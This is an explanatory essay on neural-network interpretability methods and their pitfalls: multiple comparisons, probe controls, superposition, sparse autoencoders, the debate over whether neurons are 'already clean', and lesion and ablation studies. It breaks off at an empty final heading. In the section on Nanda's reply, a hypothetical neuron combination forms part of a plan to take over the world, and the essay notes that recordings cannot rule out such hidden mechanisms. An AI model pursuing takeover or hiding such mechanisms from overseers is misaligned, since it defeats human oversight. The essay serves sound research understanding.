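A brain scan measures thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels, at once. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found voxels in the salmon's brain whose signal was significantly related to the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the story as a warning to people who study neural networks.

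The mistake was failing to account for the number of tests. Suppose a scan has 10,000 voxels, and a researcher accepts any relationship that chance alone would produce one time in 1,000. About ten voxels will then pass the test even if none of the relationships is real. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that risk to at most 5%, the researcher has to set the threshold for each voxel at 0.05/10,000, or one in 200,000.

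There are even more places to look in a language model. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, so testing each one at the one-in-a-thousand significance level would turn up about 300 "sentiment neurons" by chance.

Brain scans remained hard to interpret even after researchers corrected for the number of tests. Different research groups later analysed the same scans to answer the same question and got different results. Neuroscientists also worried about reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in a brain region that a person is, say, afraid. The conclusion is weak if the region is also active during many other mental processes, and the same problem applies to a neuron that responds to several things.

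### How a probe works

A probe is a simple model that reads a property from activations without changing them. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer's activations reveal that a sentence is about aviation. To keep the arithmetic short, let the layer have only two neurons, with activations x₁ and x₂. A linear probe computes a score,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and turns it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a positive score means "aviation". The network stays as it is. Training adjusts only the probe's own numbers, w₁, w₂ and b.

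The researcher starts with all three at zero, which gives p = 0.5 for every sentence. For each training sentence, the error is y − p, where y is 1 if the sentence is about aviation and 0 if not. The researcher multiplies each error by that sentence's activations and adds up the results. With the four training sentences in the table below, this gives:

0.5 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 2) − 0.5 × (1, 3) = (2, −2)

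Moving the weights by half of this total makes them (1, −1). The errors themselves add up to zero, so b does not change, and the probe's score is now x₁ − x₂.

| Sentence | About aviation? | x₁, x₂ | Score | Probe correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | yes | 2, 1 | 1 | yes |
| Training 2 | yes | 3, 0 | 3 | yes |
| Training 3 | no | 0, 2 | −2 | yes |
| Training 4 | no | 1, 3 | −2 | yes |
| Test 1 | yes | 4, 1 | 3 | yes |
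| Test 2 | yes | 1, 2 | −1 | no |
| Test 3 | no | 0, 1 | −1 | yes |
| Test 4 | no | 2, 3 | −1 | yes |

Real probes take many such steps and read hundreds or thousands of activations. The probe is right about all four sentences it trained on, but it should be judged on new ones, and it gets three out of four new sentences right (75%). Even that means little with so few sentences, because coin tosses would get at least three right nearly a third of the time.

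### Present but unused

Suppose that the next layer of this network depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂. Adding 1 to x₁ and subtracting 1 from x₂ raises the probe's score by 2, enough to move a sentence from "not aviation" to "aviation". The sum stays the same, so nothing later in the network changes. The activations contain the information and the probe reads it correctly, but the network doesn't use it.

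A better probe would not show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes, because the probe's accuracy depends on the activations and the researcher's labels, not on the network's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the general error as measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, for instance when someone shows that a probe can decode a concept and reports that the network computes it. A network may well contain information it never uses, since the words it takes as input carry many kinds of clues.

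A poor score is also hard to interpret, because a linear probe can only find properties that lie roughly along a straight line. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a network that had learned the position of a car on a hill but did not represent it along a straight line. When researchers moved the activations in a straight line from one position to another, the output became garbled along the way, and on some lines the car jumped to a different place altogether.

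### Controls for probes

A probe with many adjustable weights can learn the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. For a probe that reads parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "runway" might always have label 3 and "tulip" always label 1. The network cannot have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up after it was trained. A probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's label.

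Hewitt and Liang measured a probe's selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on random ones. If one probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, while a smaller probe gets 95% and 60%, the smaller probe is better evidence about the network, even though it is less accurate on parts of speech.

Another control uses the same task but an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple probe on the averaged activations still predicted whether the sentences were positive or negative with what the paper calls nontrivial accuracy. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so the average presumably keeps some trace of words like "wonderful" or "dreadful", and the probe can learn which traces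 go with praise.

So the paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. With 20 copies, the trained network would beat them all by chance one time in 21, just under the usual 5% threshold. When such a test was applied to probes in the paper, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller. Wind-tunnel engineers similarly run the tunnel with the mounting but without the wing, and subtract the force on the mounting.

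Training the probe on shuffled labels tests whether it could have fitted any labels. Comparison with a fully random network shows how much of the result comes from the words and the architecture alone, while comparison with a partly trained network shows whether the information arrived early or late in training. In the invented example above, the probe could pass all these tests, because training might have created the difference x₁ − x₂ as a by-product. Passing them would make it more credible that the trained network contains the information, but would not show whether the network uses it.

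### Why one neuron may respond to several things

A probe requires the researcher to name the property in advance. The obvious way to find out what a network represents without guessing is to do what Hubel and Wiesel did and see what excites a single neuron. The results are often baffling. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a neuron in an image network that responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they have several meanings.

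The most influential explanation is superposition, described earlier, in which a network fits in extra features by letting their directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains it with two neurons that represent five features, which can be pictured as five arrows pointing from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. Each arrow v has length 1, and neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. As in the first section, v·x measures how strongly a feature is present in the activations x. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then v·x is 1 for that feature, cos 72° = 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly identifies the active feature.

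If the first and third features are active together, their arrows partly cancel. Each then reads only 0.19, while the second feature, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. The network would therefore respond to "dog" plus "heart" as if the input were "apple". Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, which are common in language. It also automatically produces polysemantic neurons, because five arrows in a plane cannot all lie along two axes.

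*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, and cites work in which they arose in a network with enough neurons for all its features. Whether a neuron is polysemantic can also depend on the observer's list of features. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) built two small networks by hand, one with single-meaning neurons and one with mixed ones. If the observer describes the inputs with axes turned by 45 degrees, the first network's neurons count as mixed and the second's as single-meaning, although neither network has changed.

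### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, a researcher might recover them by looking for a long list of directions of which only a few are needed at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns such a list. It takes the activations x and calculates a strength for each candidate feature,

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make this quantity small:

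|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the weight of the second penalty. Afterwards someone looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and tries to name what they share.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied it to the early layers of InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons had blocked the first attempts to trace circuits, and split some of these neurons into features that were easier to interpret.

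The penalty on extra features is based on a guess about how the network works, and the pentagon shows what happens when the guess is wrong. When the first and third features are both active at strength 1, the activations lie exactly along the second direction, with length 0.62. The autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly with the two true features, with a penalty of 2λ, or with the one false feature, with a penalty of 0.62λ. Training favors the smaller penalty, so the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations perfectly and still identify the wrong feature.

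The salmon test is harder for these methods to pass than for a probe, because nobody has specified what they should find. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers in 2025 trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still got features that looked interpretable. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer, had failed a similar test in 2018, when researchers randomised the weights and found that the maps could still look plausible.

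Part of the reason may be that text is already sparse, since any one sentence is about only a few of the things it could be about, and a random network preserves much of that pattern. Some features in trained networks clearly come from learned computation, but researchers often can't distinguish those from the rest using the average scores they commonly report. This weakens the evidence from galleries of neat-looking features, but it doesn't show that a trained network's features are an illusion. Whether sparse autoencoders have proved useful in practice is a separate question, covered in the discussion of deployed models.

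### Cammarata's "already clean" networks

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that much of the trouble with single neurons came from misreading them. He had helped create the standard view by co-writing the 2020 paper that made InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 the textbook case of polysemanticity, because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

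Cammarata looked at the pictures again for one thing they might have in common and proposed a V shape. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it fires for V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes lower its activation. These extra cases make the reading persuasive, since a label that merely summed up the original pictures would not be expected to fit flames or exclude a dobermann. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the feature underlying both.

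Cammarata thinks most remaining mixtures arise through a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds offshoots during training. One language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which contains no "iy". In extracts quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, another neuron fired on "pr" but also on stretches of encoded web addresses, and when Cammarata decoded the addresses he found "pr" words. Recursive generalisation puts related things into one neuron because the network has treated them as similar, unlike superposition, which combines unrelated things because they rarely occur together.

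His figures have drawn most of the attention, and they measure different things.

| Model and year | What was examined | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | a short explanation by GPT-4 accounts for over half the variation in the neuron's activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | a random sample of 500 neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | one main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |

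The 2023 figure comes from a project Cammarata worked on at OpenAI, and it matches the 5,203 neurons reported in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A pole is presumably one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose positive and negative values mean different things has two poles. Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, a large open model, Cammarata classifies about 7% as having two related functions and 2–4% as not yet understood. He calls this audit preliminary, and the extracts in thezvi don't include a sample size.

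The 1.7% and 90% figures are hard to compare because they use different standards of success. An explanation that accounts for over half the variation has to predict how strongly a neuron fires from one word to the next, while "one main meaning" allows offshoots and depends on someone's judgement of what belongs together. As thezvi warns, nobody has measured a jump from 1.7% to 90% by the same standard. Sampling isn't the problem, since a random sample of 500 for GPT-2 XL has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

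Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* defends the essay with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. Italy makes or grows all of them, though the list looks random at first. But six objects chosen at random would probably have something in common too, if a clever person or a language model searched long enough. The Italian explanation becomes worth believing once it correctly predicts that the neuron will fire for Italian shoes but not for German sports cars. It would also help to run the same tools on fake neurons, made by mixing the examples from two real ones, and count how often the tools still found one main job.

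### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought that the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic, IBTimes UK reports.

His other objection would hold even if Cammarata's readings were correct. We may understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee that we understand all of it. The example in Hindustan Times is a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Pictures of cats and pool tables would never reveal that second use. A label based on the inputs that excite a neuron most gives little information about weak activations or combinations, and 307,200 neurons make about 47 billion possible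 pairs. This may not matter much to someone who wants a rough map of a network, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to rule out a dangerous mechanism.

Other work from 2026 offers some support for each side. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders, which supports Cammarata's view that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption and uses language models to split a neuron's description into separate conditions and group them by similarity. The same neuron might have one cluster for causation and another for prepositions. A reader sympathetic to Cammarata could argue that both clusters stem from a single function, and the recordings alone would not show whether that is true.

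*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looked for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that support a common computation. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed its tests within at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, with examples ranging from grammatical agreement to arithmetic. This result is respectable but far below 90%, although it is harder for a group to pass a test of what it does than to have a recognisable meaning.

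### A first follow-up

Nobody appears to have replicated Cammarata's percentages yet, and the technical companion paper he promised had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the essay. The closest thing to a follow-up concerns one of his demonstrations. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after 18 neurons labelled "Lion King" were removed. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without those neurons, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed instead.

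*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) asked how much such a demonstration proves, using smaller models and different neurons. In one experiment, a small Qwen model answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. A researcher might naturally have called the 12 "capital city neurons".

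Yavuz then looked at the recordings and found that the 12 neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. Replacing their values with those from a question about another capital did not change the answer. The model seemed to depend on a steady signal from these neurons, and there was no sign that they carried information specific to Paris. In a second experiment, which used two-step questions like the Lion King riddle, values from another question did disrupt the answer. The study is a pilot with at most 11 usable questions per model in the second experiment, and it does not test Cammarata's own 18 neurons.

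### What a recording can rule out

In the capital-city experiment, recording corrected an impression that removing neurons had created. If a set of activations is the same for two inputs, the rest of the network cannot use them to distinguish the inputs. Researchers can conclude this without intervening on the network, but they still have to check every route the information could take, because an attention head in a later layer can copy it from another position in the text.

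The positive claim is weaker. If a probe does well on new inputs, and clearly better than it does with random labels or a random network, then the trained network holds the information in a readable form. Sparse autoencoders and lists of examples that strongly activate a unit suggest what else the network might hold. None of this shows that the behaviour depends on the information. In the two-neuron example, a researcher could settle the question by reading the next layer's weights and seeing that it uses only the sum. A large model has dozens of later layers, each of which may use a direction a little or only in certain contexts, so researchers usually find it easier to change the activations and watch the output.

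## Removing parts: from brain lesions to ablation

Neurologists learned which regions of the brain matter for speech, sight and movement largely from patients in whom those regions were damaged. Such damage is called a lesion, whether a stroke or a surgeon causes it. Ablation is the corresponding experiment on an artificial network. Unlike a recording, both can provide evidence that a behaviour depends on a particular part.

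### What a lesion can show

Suppose a patient with damage to one region can still read but can no longer do arithmetic. The region might be where the brain does arithmetic, or arithmetic might just be harder. If reading needs 40% of some shared mental resource and arithmetic needs 70%, a patient who has lost half of that resource will read normally and fail at arithmetic, wherever the damage is.

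Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient can do task B but not task A, and another can do A but not B. A single shared resource can't explain both patients, because anyone with enough of it for the more demanding task also has enough for the other. Reading disorders are a standard example. People with phonological dyslexia can read familiar words, even irregular ones like "yacht", but have trouble with made-up words like "blay". Some people with surface dyslexia can read made-up words but have trouble with irregular ones.

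Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that very different systems could produce even a double dissociation. For example, some patients lose long-term memory and keep short-term memory, while others do the reverse. This would happen if the two kinds of memory used completely separate systems, but also if they shared one large, complicated system with only two special parts, one for each kind. The pattern also doesn't show what those two parts do.

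In 1961 the psychologist Richard Gregory compared inferring a brain region's function from a lesion to removing parts from a radio. If the radio howls after someone takes out a resistor, it doesn't follow that the resistor's function was to suppress howling. The remaining parts produce the howl, running without a component the circuit was designed to include. Likewise, the rest of the brain produces a patient's behaviour after a lesion.

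### Silencing a region and destroying it

Researchers who work with animals can silence a brain region temporarily, with drugs or cooling for minutes or hours, or with light for milliseconds. Otchy and colleagues (2015) found that this can do more harm than destroying the region. When they silenced one region of the forebrain in songbirds, the birds' song broke down, but birds in which they had destroyed the same region recovered their song within days.

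*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* summarises the explanation. Silencing the region disturbed a second area downstream of it, and this spoiled the song. After a permanent lesion, the downstream area gradually brought its own activity back to normal, and the song returned. From the temporary experiment alone, researchers would have credited the silenced region with a job that another area was doing.

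Recovery can also mislead, because it can mean either that the region was never needed or that another has taken over. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which both control eye movements, show how one region can take over from another. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, explains that each has its own direct connection to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and that stimulating either one makes the eyes jump. Animals that permanently lose one area have only temporary trouble with eye movements, but those that lose both have lasting trouble.

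*What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a paper on hearing, mentions an argument that if an animal recovers a behaviour after losing a brain region, the region is permissive, meaning that it allows the behaviour without supplying the information that shapes it. The two eye-movement areas are a reason to be cautious about this argument, because an animal recovers from losing either one even though each can evidently start a movement by itself.

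Ablation avoids some of these difficulties. A drug can spread beyond the region an experimenter wants to silence, or miss part of it, but a researcher can switch off exactly one attention head. But an ablated network has no time to recover. Its weights stay fixed, so later layers have to work with the altered input, as the songbird's downstream area did at first. In this respect ablation is more like temporary silencing than a permanent lesion, and it carries the same risk of mistaking the side effects of removing a part for the part's function.

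### Lesions in simulated networks

Psychologists have deliberately damaged artificial networks since at least 1978, usually to understand patients rather than networks. Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a network to turn written words into their meanings, then damaged it to try to explain deep dyslexia, in which a patient may read "river" as "ocean" and also confuses words that look alike. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, write that there was little understanding of why such different symptoms occur together in virtually all known patients.

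A single injury to the network produced both kinds of error. The network's activity settled over several steps into a stable pattern that represented a meaning, and after damage it sometimes settled into the pattern for a related word. Severely damaged networks could still identify the right category when they could no longer identify the right word. Damage to almost any part of the network produced this mixture of errors, so if the brain behaves like the network, doctors can infer very little from a patient's errors about where the injury is.

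Bullinaria and Chater asked whether a network without separate modules could still produce a double dissociation. One of their networks had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units (the neurons between input and output) and 8 outputs. It learned to copy a string of eight binary digits, except that it had to flip the last three digits if the first four were all the same. So 10100110 stayed as it was, but 11110110 became 11110001. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the rule and 32 the exception. The table shows the effects of damaging the trained network in different ways.

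| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Remove one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Rescale all the weights together | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Bullinaria and Chater concluded that a few units and connections happened to have a large influence on the output, without performing any identifiable function on their own. Someone who saw only the results for the two connections might infer that the network had one module for the rule and another for the exception. They even found dissociations in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In 85 of 10,000 trials, these networks showed a difference that their statistical test predicted would occur only once in 10,000. On another task, they found far fewer dissociations than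 the same test predicted.

The double dissociations disappeared in larger networks. Bullinaria's *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* summarises his 1995 study with Chater, in which damage to networks with many spare units consistently destroyed the exceptions before the rule. This happens because examples that follow a rule all push the weights in the same direction during training, so the network learns them early and ends up well past the threshold for a correct answer. Suppose that an output has to exceed 0.5, and that the network gives 0.95 for a regular item and 0.7 for an exception. Damage that lowers both by 0.3 leaves the regular item correct and makes the exception wrong. Damage spread evenly over the network can't make the regular item wrong while leaving the exception correct.

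The small networks were therefore misleading about large ones, much as small wind tunnels were about thick wings, because a single unit matters much more when there are only 16 of them. But a double dissociation in a larger network does not prove that the network has modules either. Bullinaria describes work by David Plaut, who damaged a more complex reading network in two places and got opposite deficits for concrete and abstract words, although neither place was a module in the usual sense. Chater later concluded that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that each case must be judged on its merits.

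Random damage can also fail to reveal modules that do exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagined a network of 400 units containing two modules of 100 units each. If someone removes 20 units at random, the chance of leaving a particular module intact is about three in a thousand, so nearly every lesion will harm both. Researchers who work on language models today can choose which units to remove, but they first need a way to guess which ones belong together.

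### What to put in a component's place

A surgeon can remove brain tissue and leave a gap, but the later layers of a network need a numerical input from every component. Anyone who ablates a component therefore has to replace its output with another value, and the result depends on which value they choose.

A component might output 6 for sentences about aviation and 4 for all others. If the two kinds of sentence are equally common, its output averages 5 and varies by 1 in either direction. Later components received only 4 or 6 from it during training, so they can treat the 5 as a fixed background and read the difference from it. One might subtract 5 to get +1 for aviation and −1 for anything else.

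In zero ablation, the researcher runs the model on a sentence, sets the component's output to 0 and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. The later component now receives −5, five times as large as anything it normally receives.

For mean ablation, the researcher runs the model on many sentences, averages the component's outputs, and puts this average, 5, in place of the component's output for every sentence. The later component gets 0, which removes the information about aviation and keeps the background.

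In resample ablation, the researcher picks another sentence at random, records the component's output for that sentence and inserts it in place of the original output. The later component always receives a value that occurs in normal use, but half the time that value is wrong for the original sentence.

| Replacement | In place of 6 | In place of 4 | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 26 |
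| Mean | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Resample | 6 or 4 | 6 or 4 | 2 |

In general, if the output has mean m and variance v, the average squared change is m² + v for zero ablation, v for mean ablation and 2v for resample ablation. Here m² is 25 and v is 1, so nearly all of the change from zeroing is unrelated to aviation. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn that when performance falls after zeroing, researchers can't tell whether the unit was important or the model was in an abnormal state. Yavuz's "capital city neurons" were an example, since their activations hardly varied between questions.

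The result of mean ablation depends on which sentences are averaged. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across a set of inputs and preserve what is constant. This helps a researcher study one task while leaving general grammar intact. But if every sentence in the set is about aviation, the average is 6, and the "ablated" component still signals aviation. The mean can also be an abnormal value, like the 5 in the example, which the component never outputs.

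Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does harm. It deletes information about the input, and it may also "spoof" the later layers by inserting false or inconsistent information. They propose searching for the constant that harms the model's performance least. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so if another equally uninformative replacement does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

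They tried this on GPT-2 small, using sentences that it has to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. So for a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from inserting the zero rather than from losing information. The best constant is specific to one set of prompts, so the damage it does isn't a measure of a component's importance in general.

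The names of these methods do not always show what researchers did. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a paper on how language models cope with corrupted text, also uses the term "mean-ablate" for heads. There it means making a head attend equally to every position so far, so that at the tenth position each one gets a weight of one-tenth. The head still moves information but no longer selects it, and the averaging is over positions in one text rather than over many texts.

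### Deleting selective neurons

Hubel and Wiesel's recordings encouraged the idea that a neuron which responds to one kind of thing must be important for recognising it. Morcos and colleagues tested this on image networks in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They gave each unit a selectivity score,

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's average activity for the class of images that excites it most and b is its average for all the other classes. The score is 0 for a unit that treats every class alike and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then deleted units and measured how much accuracy fell.

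Selective units were no more important than the rest. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from deletion was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less harm. Zeroing units in the CIFAR-10 networks unexpectedly did less damage than setting them to their mean activation, so the usual preference for mean ablation does not always hold.

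*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure, because some units matter a great deal for particular classes. Suppose a network recognises each of ten classes 90% of the time. If deleting one unit lowers its accuracy on cats to 60% and raises it to 93% on each of the others, overall accuracy falls only to 89.7%. As a control, the study compared deleting units with deleting random directions in the activations. Units were more closely tied to particular classes than random directions were, but only slightly more important for overall accuracy.

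Other replies pointed to redundancy. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original result for single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they deleted many units together. Dalvi and colleagues found that deleting units selective for linguistic features did more harm than deleting less selective ones.

Deleting a unit can show whether a trained network relies on it, but not whether the network had to develop selective units at all. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). The networks did not need selective units to perform well, and in some cases did better without them. This is strong evidence against treating selectivity as a sign of importance, though it doesn't contradict the finding that a network may come to rely on a unit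 selective for one class once it has developed one.

### Backup heads

A clear example of redundancy comes from the language model GPT-2 small, which usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) worked backwards from this prediction to find the attention heads behind it. In the proposed circuit, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others stop later heads from attending to "John", and a few "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers knocked out the name movers, heads that did not normally copy the name began copying it. The researchers called these "backup name movers".

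Self-repair of this kind makes single ablations misleading. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and head B adds 2 only when A is ablated. Ablating A then lowers the score by only 1.

| Ablated | A adds | B adds | Total | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | – |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Ablating one head at a time would suggest that A contributes 1 and B contributes nothing, but together they contribute 3. This resembles the case of the two eye-movement areas, except that B takes over immediately, within the same calculation.

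Researchers can measure the repair if they know what A contributes directly. Ablating A removes a direct contribution of 3, but the score falls by only 1, so later components have made up the other 2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this comparison for every head in Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million pieces of ordinary text. For each head, it averaged only the 2% of cases with the largest direct effect, to avoid measuring noise. For many heads in the later layers, the components that followed made up part of the loss, but a small but noticeable loss usually remained.

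Some of what looks like backup after an ablation is a reduction in suppression. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of a name when earlier heads have raised it. If a name mover adds 3 and such a head subtracts 1 in response, removing the name mover also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair in the two-name task to two heads of this type. This explanation doesn't require that the heads exist to protect the model against damage.

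Whole layers compensate for each other too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another increased its contribution. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

Brains can compensate just as abruptly. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced the hippocampal cells that had been active when an animal was in a place where it received cocaine. A different set of cells, quiet until then, became active instead.

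One remedy is to ablate components in combination, but there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three. Researchers need other evidence, such as each head's direct contribution, to decide which groups to try.

### The search for a language network

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a standard test for finding the brain's language regions. Neuroscientists scan people while they read sentences and lists of made-up words, and look for the tissue that is more active for the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave 18 language models 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, and recorded every number at the output of every layer. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each, that makes 131,072 units. They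 ranked the units by

t = (s − n) / √(v₁/240 + v₂/240)

where s and n are a unit's average activations for sentences and for made-up words, and v₁ and v₂ are the corresponding variances. The highest-ranking units became the model's "language network".

They then ablated these units in ten of the models and measured performance on three collections of language tests. As a control, they ablated the same number of units chosen at random from the rest, and repeated the draw three times. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three of the models.

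| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% | Random 0.125% | Top 1% | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 69.2 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 49.0 | 67.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

Across the ten models, removing the top 0.125% of units had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" with its top 1% of units removed, but finished the sentence correctly with random units removed.

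Hanna and colleagues think these results could have a different explanation. Some units in language models have activations up to twenty times as large as others in the same layer, and even recording their values less precisely can ruin a model. If the test for language units happened to select these outliers, zeroing them would severely damage the model whether or not they had anything to do with language.

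The formula for t weakens this objection a little. Making all of a unit's activations twenty times as large would multiply both the top and bottom of the fraction by twenty and leave t unchanged, so a unit doesn't rank highly just because its activations are large. An outlier could still rank highly if it responded slightly but consistently more to sentences. The random controls matched the language units in number but not in activation size. Controls with equally large activations, or mean ablation instead of zeroing, would better test the two explanations.

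The study also lacks the second half of a double dissociation. People with damage to the brain's language regions can often still do arithmetic, but a language model receives its sums and puzzles as text, so when it loses the ability to process text it fails at everything, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge. They also looked for separate units for demanding reasoning and for working out what other people believe, and found evidence for the first in three of ten models and for the second in four. Some of the failures to find such units are hard to interpret. Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 24.75% on four-option mathematics questions before any ablation, which is what guessing would give, so it showed no ability that ablation could remove.

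Hanna and colleagues used circuits to look for a similar division in five models. They compared tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with tasks that use language for something else, such as naming a country's capital. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced the activity everywhere else with activity from a misleading sentence.

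The circuits for two form tasks typically shared 15% of their combined connections, only slightly more than the 11% shared by the circuits for a form task and a task of the other type. This is evidence against a single language network. But circuits for form tasks performed other form tasks better than they performed tasks of the other type, so there may still be a looser separation between the two types.

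### Controls in 2026

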